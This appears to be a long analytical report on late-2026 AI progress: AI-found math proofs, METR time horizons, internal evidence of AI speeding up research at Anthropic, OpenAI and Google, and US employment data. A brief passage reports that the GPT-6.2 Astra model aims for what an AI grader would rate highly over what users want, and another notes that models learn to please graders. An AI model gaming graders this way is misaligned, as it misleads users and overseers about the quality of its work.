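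Lean can't check whether someone has translated the original problem correctly. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their own AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site has a separate category for valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The risk of a mistranslation varies a lot between results. The statement for a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the strongest results in the collection, is nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition, so a mistake would be easy to spot.

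The models behind the largest results aren't public, but released models can also solve open problems. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that a group theorist named two problems in an interview as good targets for AI. A few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, obtained with GPT-5.6 Sol.

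#### Proofs that nobody can follow

The models do much worse at writing proofs that help people understand why a theorem is true, a quality no program can check. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, finds that the ideas are buried in the AI proofs she has examined, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). She points out that developers train models to find answers rather than to help people understand them. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a colleague who looked up OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems and said the paper would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

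In July, Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later, a major advance on Hadamard matrices appeared, but with no indication of how a person or an AI had found it.

Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. But this task was also checkable, because a computer can count the lines and Lean can confirm that each shorter version still works. People who read the 76,000-line proof may still learn nothing from it.

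Within mathematics, then, the same kind of model is superhuman at work a computer can check and apparently mediocre at work it can't. This fits narrow superiority well. However, the evidence that the model is mediocre is only mathematicians' impressions, and OpenAI had little reason to make 722 manuscripts pleasant to read. A developer might get much better explanations by training a model to explain proofs and having mathematicians grade the results.

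Poor explanations also limit what people can do with the results. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372. He expects uses to follow if mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave that to AI as well.

### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR measures it mainly on programming, machine learning and computer security tasks, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates.

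Suppose an agent completes 98% of ten-minute tasks, 70% of two-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those points crosses 50% at about four hours, so the agent's time horizon is four hours. The agent itself may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can run unattended.

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

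The growth rate is more trustworthy than the 27-hour horizon. Long tasks are expensive to time, and in the test version described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more had measured human times, so METR had to estimate the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable because the test had too few tasks that hard. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

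A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that help the machine. Every task is self-contained and has clear criteria for success, and METR compares the agent with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who works more slowly than an experienced employee would. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list to add that the original tasks involved no other agents to cooperate or compete with and rarely penalised mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because paid programming includes plenty of self-contained tasks with good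 tests. But he is right that AI's time horizon on a shopkeeper's tasks could be completely different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Work that people have to grade

METR's November report also included tasks that need human graders. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. But models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were graded "clearly below the bar".

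These two findings are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass without being one that METR would want to run. It would also help to know how many human designs the same researchers would find useful, because most first ideas for an evaluation are probably not very good, whoever has them. The improvement over the year is still important. It came on a task that no automatic checker can score, and it shouldn't have happened if models' skills at this kind of work had stalled.

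In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, before Opus 5.5 was released, METR had tested it on similar material, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

In an earlier study, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole than when it ran automatic tests on the same work. A time horizon based on automatic tests therefore overstates how much finished work an employer would get, even in programming, one of the fields where AI performs best.

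#### Ordinary paid work

Two tests from 2025 were designed to cover a wider range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. When GDPval launched in September, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, launched a month later by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

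These scores are out of date, since the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, but the difference between the two tests is still instructive. People graded both, and both covered ordinary paid work, but the success rates differed almost twentyfold. In the same autumn, a journalist could reasonably have reported that AI could do half of office work or almost none of it, depending on the test. Large projects with many files and a demanding client were much harder than well-described tasks with a single deliverable.

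OpenAI now reports results on an internal second version of GDPval. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi observes that Anthropic's best models reached similar maximum scores to OpenAI's in most of the charts that accompanied its November release. He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as much better at solving extremely hard problems than at working out what a user wants. The model also tends to aim for whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. He says most of the feedback on the model was negative.

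This is one writer's summary of users' complaints, so it deserves much less weight than a controlled test. But the complaints concern working out what a vague request means, which most tests leave out because their instructions have already been written and checked. For example, an insurer's customer who writes "sort out my claim" may want money, an apology or just someone to answer the phone.

Writing is even harder to grade. In late November, thezvi thought AI systems were still remarkably bad at it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, called Google's Gemini 4 Neon great at writing, while the journalist Kelsey Piper preferred Astra for fiction and found it very hard to get good prose from any model. They wrote better when she asked them to predict the next scene of an obscure detective novel than when she just asked them to write, so a low score on writing may partly reflect how the model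 was prompted.

### Missing scores and hidden answer keys

Comparing AI's performance on checkable and uncheckable work is difficult, and better models won't change that, because tasks that are hard to check are also hard to turn into benchmarks. A research group that wants thousands of cheap, repeatable results will choose tasks a program can score, and developers can use those same tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers therefore know most about AI's performance on the kind of work they can most easily train it to do.

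Even the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* are limited to ones for which a specially written program could recognise a correct solution. This excludes equally open questions such as "what should mathematicians study next?"

The lack of a test score for a task doesn't mean that AI systems do it badly. If an AI system ran corner shops better than any human shopkeeper, no major benchmark would currently show it. A model could also perform terribly at an untested job for years without lowering its average on any index.

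The cost of testing makes this worse. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Those tasks would be graded automatically. If an expert also had to spend four hours judging each attempt, six attempts at each task would add 1,200 hours for every new model. Few organisations could afford to repeat that often enough to measure a trend.

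Further analysis of existing results doesn't solve the problem. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records for simple properties of tasks that would explain where agents do well, and found almost none. But the original METR tasks could all be scored automatically, so the data can't show how much checkability matters.

#### Where the answer key comes from

Many tests of judgement avoid the problem by bringing in an answer key from somewhere else.

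| Task | Who or what decides | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events | The events themselves | Whether the forecaster asked the right question |
| Diagnosing old medical cases | The diagnosis that later tests confirmed | How to treat a patient when nobody ever finds out |
| Office tasks and freelance projects | People comparing the AI's work with a professional's | Deciding what work needed doing |
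| Rating philosophical arguments | Ratings that already exist | Insight that the original raters lacked |

AI systems have performed about as well as professional forecasters in contests where every question eventually had an answer. This is good evidence that AI can reach a high level on tasks that take a long time to get an answer, but much weaker evidence about tasks that never get one.

An answer key made of human ratings has a different limitation, which is that a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw in an argument that all the raters had missed. Such a test can't easily detect when a model is better than people, though it can detect when one is worse. So test results are unlikely to show AI far exceeding people at philosophy, even if it does. AI's superiority appears confined to checkable tasks partly because those are the only tasks where it can be proved to a sceptical human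 judge.

Blind comparisons are better in this respect because they don't need a reference answer. If experts preferred an AI's business plans to those of the best human managers nine times out of ten, that would be evidence of superiority. But the experts would still be judging plans on paper, and the medical experiments with rubrics showed that a model readily learns to produce work that graders like. The most convincing test would be to carry out the plans and measure the profits, which is expensive and slow.

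### A growing gap or a fixed lag

Some evidence suggests that the gap is widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, likely because models take that test without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If Epoch AI is right, progress depends on what developers train models to do as well as on what a program can check. However, the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

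Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the stronger claim that AI is falling further behind benchmark trends on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A projection from benchmarks gives lengths 33 to 41 times greater. The gap exists partly because METR times newcomers, who can be several times slower than experienced employees. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. Even if AI trails a projection, it can still improve quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

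Whether a gap is widening also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 99% in programming and from 40% to 60% in business planning. The gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 39, but the model now fails forty times as often at planning as at programming, up from six times. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Without such units, the same results can be correctly described as showing either a widening or a closing gap.

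Measuring the lag in months, rather than comparing scores, avoids some of this trouble. The lag is how long ago AI was as good at programming as it now is at something else. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, with time horizons at different levels. Suppose the horizon for some kind of office work is about 16 minutes, a hundredth of the 27 hours in software. If it also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours in two years, and the lag would stay at two years. If it doubled only once a year, it would take more than six and a half years to reach 27 hours, and software would be much further ahead by then.

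METR's comparison between fields favours a roughly fixed lag. But METR could draw trends only for fields that already had benchmarks, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that has none. Although evaluation design is the best example of a hard-to-check task with any history of results, it has only two verbal grades, a year apart, which show improvement but not whether the lag is constant.

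The results are consistent with AI improving broadly but clearly surpassing people only on tasks with checkable answers. Models have improved at tasks that only people can grade, which is evidence against the version of narrow superiority in which AI's other abilities stay the same, but not against one in which AI keeps improving at those tasks and still remains below skilled people for decades. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, it could be hard for some time to distinguish a two-year lag on these tasks from a twenty-year one.

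## Measurements inside AI companies

Public tests can show how quickly models improve, but not how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. Measuring that requires data from inside the companies, such as the scores of unreleased models, records of who did which work, and spending on computers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that the existing evidence consists mostly of benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of their research the companies have automated.

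A randomised trial would be the cleanest test, but such trials have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. When it started a larger trial in August 2025, more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so METR thinks the new trial understates the benefit.

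Data from AI companies bear on three claims that people often conflate: that AI speeds up AI research, that this speed-up is growing, and, most boldly, that the acceleration is self-sustaining, continuing even without growth in staff or computers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside look at any AI company. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November.

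They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the computing power used for each kind of training. They also saw staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, according to long quotations in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They held about 15 interviews with key staff and frequently met two Anthropic researchers to discuss the data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

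METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

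The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

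METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a speed-up of around two times, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on an unusual benchmark or formula. They do less to establish the shape of the curve, which is the subject of the best published objection.

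Ord objects that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company's index normally rises 10 points a year and one huge training run adds another 9. The index rises 19 points that year, as it would if the company had nearly doubled its pace, but only 10 the next year. When Ord allows for such a jump, Anthropic's speed-up falls to about 1.4.

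thezvi replies that the later internal models don't fit this account. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue for a single step at Mythos and an unchanged rate on either side of it, but the unreleased models keep rising too steeply. That is the right kind of evidence, though three models in four months are not many. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, cited by Rodriguez, makes the different point that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but it means that the public can test Ord's objection only against the weaker half of the case.

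| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from the index with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from all its evidence | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 times |

Even Ord's figure lies within METR's range. Everyone cited in the table thinks Anthropic has sped up, but they disagree about how much.

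### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR had reason to expect no such speed-up, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever larger training runs. A company that doubles its pace has therefore probably increased some input enormously, so METR looked for such an increase.

It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, and that growth presumably still produced much of the underlying progress. But for compute to explain a doubling of the pace, its growth would have had to speed up, and METR found that this didn't account for the change.

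A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have set off the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But the effect of a one-off improvement should fade as researchers use up the ideas it made possible, and Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

That percentage is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. If the pace has instead risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, AI would be multiplying it by about 1.2 or 2.1.

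The persistence of the faster pace supports METR's view more strongly than its timing does. The timing gives some support, since the acceleration began at around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but METR thinks other causes also mattered a great deal in late 2025.

Anthropic's researchers believe that AI is helping them. One told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

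METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't necessarily an equal gain for the company. A simple calculation supports its caution. If staff really did 12 times as much useful work and the pace rose only 1.7-fold, each doubling of their output would have raised the pace by just 16%. Either the staff exaggerate, most of the extra work runs into other limits, or the newest model's help is too recent to have affected the scores.

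In METR's (2026) survey of other users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This gap may explain part of the exaggeration. People can use AI to finish many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a nicer chart or a seventh variant of an experiment. These jobs feel productive but add little to the result.

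According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, although their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only the growth of training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running AI agents.

Spending on agents belongs in both explanations. If Anthropic buys more chips and uses them to run thousands of copies of Claude as researchers, an economist can correctly record a larger input while METR correctly records a contribution from AI. The distinction hardly matters for the claim that AI speeds up research, but it matters a great deal for the claim that progress would keep accelerating without more computers.

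### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted parts include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, which did depend on redacted evidence, and to disclose that dependence.

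Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that even its own researchers and Anthropic's, who saw all of it, are very uncertain how to fit it together.

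METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic in May, judging that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

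Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But it also had an incentive to report a lower speed-up, because it had promised stronger security and closer monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since declared in a stock-market filing that it has passed the two-years-in-one threshold.

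METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up may also be too high, because Anthropic's early growth, which serves as the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 30% faster than Anthropic's, the speed-up would be about 1.5. METR lists this possibility among the main ways its estimate could be wrong, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German.

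Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against its rivals' models than against its own past, and Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up. METR offers catching up as one possible explanation, but also suggests that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but checking it against public data convinced him.

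### AI-written code and AI-led research

Companies more often publish simpler figures. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that writing eight times as much code implies a large gain in research output, though not an eightfold one. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

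Such a number can come from the common simplifying assumption that if coding is a third of a researcher's work, each 1% of extra code adds a third of 1% to research output. Eight times as much code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If coding is half of the work, output rises 2.8-fold. But the result depends heavily on how much the extra lines accomplish. If Claude takes two lines to do what a person did in one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and with coding at a third of the work, output rises only about 1.6-fold.

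A newer measure looks at who directs the work. Anthropic has built a prototype index from its internal records, including Slack messages, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task, with a person closely directing it |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a person supervising |
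| AL5 | Everything, from spotting the problem to deploying the solution |

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

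"Leads" overstates the role of a system that starts from someone else's prompt and has a supervisor. The level also describes how people divide a task without accounting for the task's importance, so fixing a broken data pipeline and designing a new training method could both count as work that Claude led.

The 26% can't by itself explain a doubling of Anthropic's pace. If the index counted hours of work, and the work Claude led took people no time, researchers would save 26% of their time and finish everything else about 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working on its own. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

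OpenAI's data show a similar division of labour. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year. OpenAI calculates that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the people did.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by kind of work and found growth in every category between January and August, especially in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was the smallest category and remained a minimal share of the output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents' help had a visible effect on the regular sessions that several teams held for colleagues with failing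 experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

### Google's steady pace

AI also wrote most of Google's production code, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

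The share of code written by AI is close to useless as a measure of research speed, because a company can have AI write most of its code and see its rate of progress either double or stay the same. A capability index is much better, though Google and Anthropic use different ones, and a change in the slope of Google's index in late summer might not have shown up by October.

Six weeks later Google's message changed. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. An executive's remark carries less weight than a measured trend, but the two may not conflict. AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn, or AI may have been doing a large share of the work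 all along and only making up for ideas becoming harder to find. In the second case, AI would be a major factor in Google's progress without having sped it up.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss* over several years, measured on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so it doesn't depend on benchmark questions. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51.

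In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead, since each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before.

This striking change eases one worry about Anthropic's index, which is that a company can raise benchmark scores by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Here the acceleration appears in pretraining, before any such training begins. It also means that a second company has a break in its trend, though at a slightly later date.

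Nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities, so the sevenfold figure doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are becoming useful. The text was also all code, so the record doesn't show whether predictions about contract law or a customer's complaint improved at the same rate. Nor does the loss curve show whether the improvements came from AI or from people with a very good idea. The suggestion in OpenAI's post that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 is a forecast rather than a measurement.

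### A faster pace and a rising pace

There is good evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that the speed-up is still growing is weaker. METR's figure of 1.9 describes a single increase in the rate of progress, after which the rate stays constant. Dramatic recursive self-improvement would require the rate to keep rising.

The index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to tell a steady 1.9 from a speed-up that began at 1.5 and has since reached 2.3. Anthropic's estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 and METR's later estimate of 1.9 don't form a rising series either, because they are based on different sets of models and the 1.5 is only a minimum.

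Other signs do suggest growth. METR saw indications that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it judges that AI's part in the acceleration has increased. AI-led work rose from 1% to 26% in only five months. In METR's survey, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These signs mostly measure how much people use AI or how they feel about it. Google's experience is a reason not to treat them as direct measures of faster progress, but it would be surprising if so much extra use had no effect.

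### Progress without more people and computers

No company's data can test the claim about self-sustaining acceleration, because every company kept adding computers. At Anthropic, training compute grew steadily during the acceleration. The 30,000 agents also run on chips, so even the contribution that METR credits to AI depends partly on hardware the company has to buy.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, data, and the computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A company may also expect no shortage of computers next year because it expects a large delivery of them, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if deliveries stopped.

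An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, security restrictions cut the chips allocated to experiments on the company's most advanced models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the idle chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. Teams evidently had experiments waiting, so more automated researchers would partly lengthen the queue. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher rose in 2026 alongside the use of its coding agents, but notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

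METR saw none of the strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that agents ran into in its NanoGPT experiment, but people at Anthropic choose the problems and can move the agents to a new one whenever the old one stops yielding improvements. People and AI together may therefore keep making progress where AI alone would stall. Whether the loop could sustain itself still has to be estimated with calculations like Cunningham and colleagues', which put it somewhat below the necessary strength.

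### Gains on work that a program can score

Nearly all of the measured acceleration is on verifiable tasks. METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the index may overstate the broader gain partly because it focuses on verifiable ones. If a company's models improved twice as fast at programming but no faster at judging whether a supplier's excuses are credible, the curve would look much the same.

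The index can also miss progress. METR found that it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, and Rodriguez gives mathematics as the example. Scores on mathematical tests haven't started rising much faster, even as AI solves problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. This is a good argument that tests with a maximum score understate what the best models can do, but it doesn't show that the gains extend beyond fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the work.

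There is little evidence from inside the laboratories about less well-defined work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal data show a sharp jump since early 2026 in Claude's success on open-ended problems, a larger improvement than the narrowest version of narrow superiority would predict. These are still mostly programming problems, set by people who know the field and can recognise a good answer. OpenAI's researchers delegate high-level planning least, and it is also the part of research that is hardest to score. They may keep it because the agents do it badly or because the researchers enjoy it, and the usage data can't show which.

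Narrow gains may be enough for recursive self-improvement, but they provide little evidence about automation in other occupations. None of these speed-up figures covers settling insurance claims or running a shop. If a laboratory doubled its pace again, its index still would not show whether claims clerks' work had become easier to automate.

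## Employment, wages and productivity data

If AI were already replacing people across the economy, national labour statistics should show rising unemployment, unusually fast growth in output per hour, and a shrinking share of income going to workers. In American data, only the decline in workers' share of income is clear, and it began decades before language models.

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Another 178,000 people left the labour force. The economy has added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but far below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. But immigration has dropped and many baby boomers are retiring, so fewer people want work. Some economists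 think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. If so, slow hiring is weak evidence that demand for workers is falling.

Totals like these could easily hide a moderate effect of AI. A monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was eliminating about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and adding about 9,000 by helping them, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports. The net loss of 16,000 is too small to detect in a single month's figures, and over a year it would add up to only about 0.1% of all jobs.

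Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, which included the 2010s. But growth in the latest year, when AI was most capable, was no faster than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT.

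Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929. The fall is consistent with broad displacement of workers, since full automation pushes labour's share towards zero in Restrepo's model. But the share was about 58% in 1970, and Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) links its long decline to weaker unions, globalisation, corporate consolidation and tax policy. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing anyone, because a chip maker's profits, which count towards total income, can grow much faster than its wage bill.

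Hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November, the smallest gain in almost six years. That is a little surprising with unemployment so low, since employers usually have to pay more when few people are looking for work. It could mean that AI is weakening workers' bargaining position, but so many other things affect average wages that the small gain isn't enough to establish this.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

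Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in a typical recent month, so AI would account for roughly one layoff in 320.

This count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never opened and teams that shrank as people left, as UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach danych przekroczyło trend* (2026) points out. An insurer could halve its claims department by not replacing clerks who retire, without adding any layoffs to Goldman's total.

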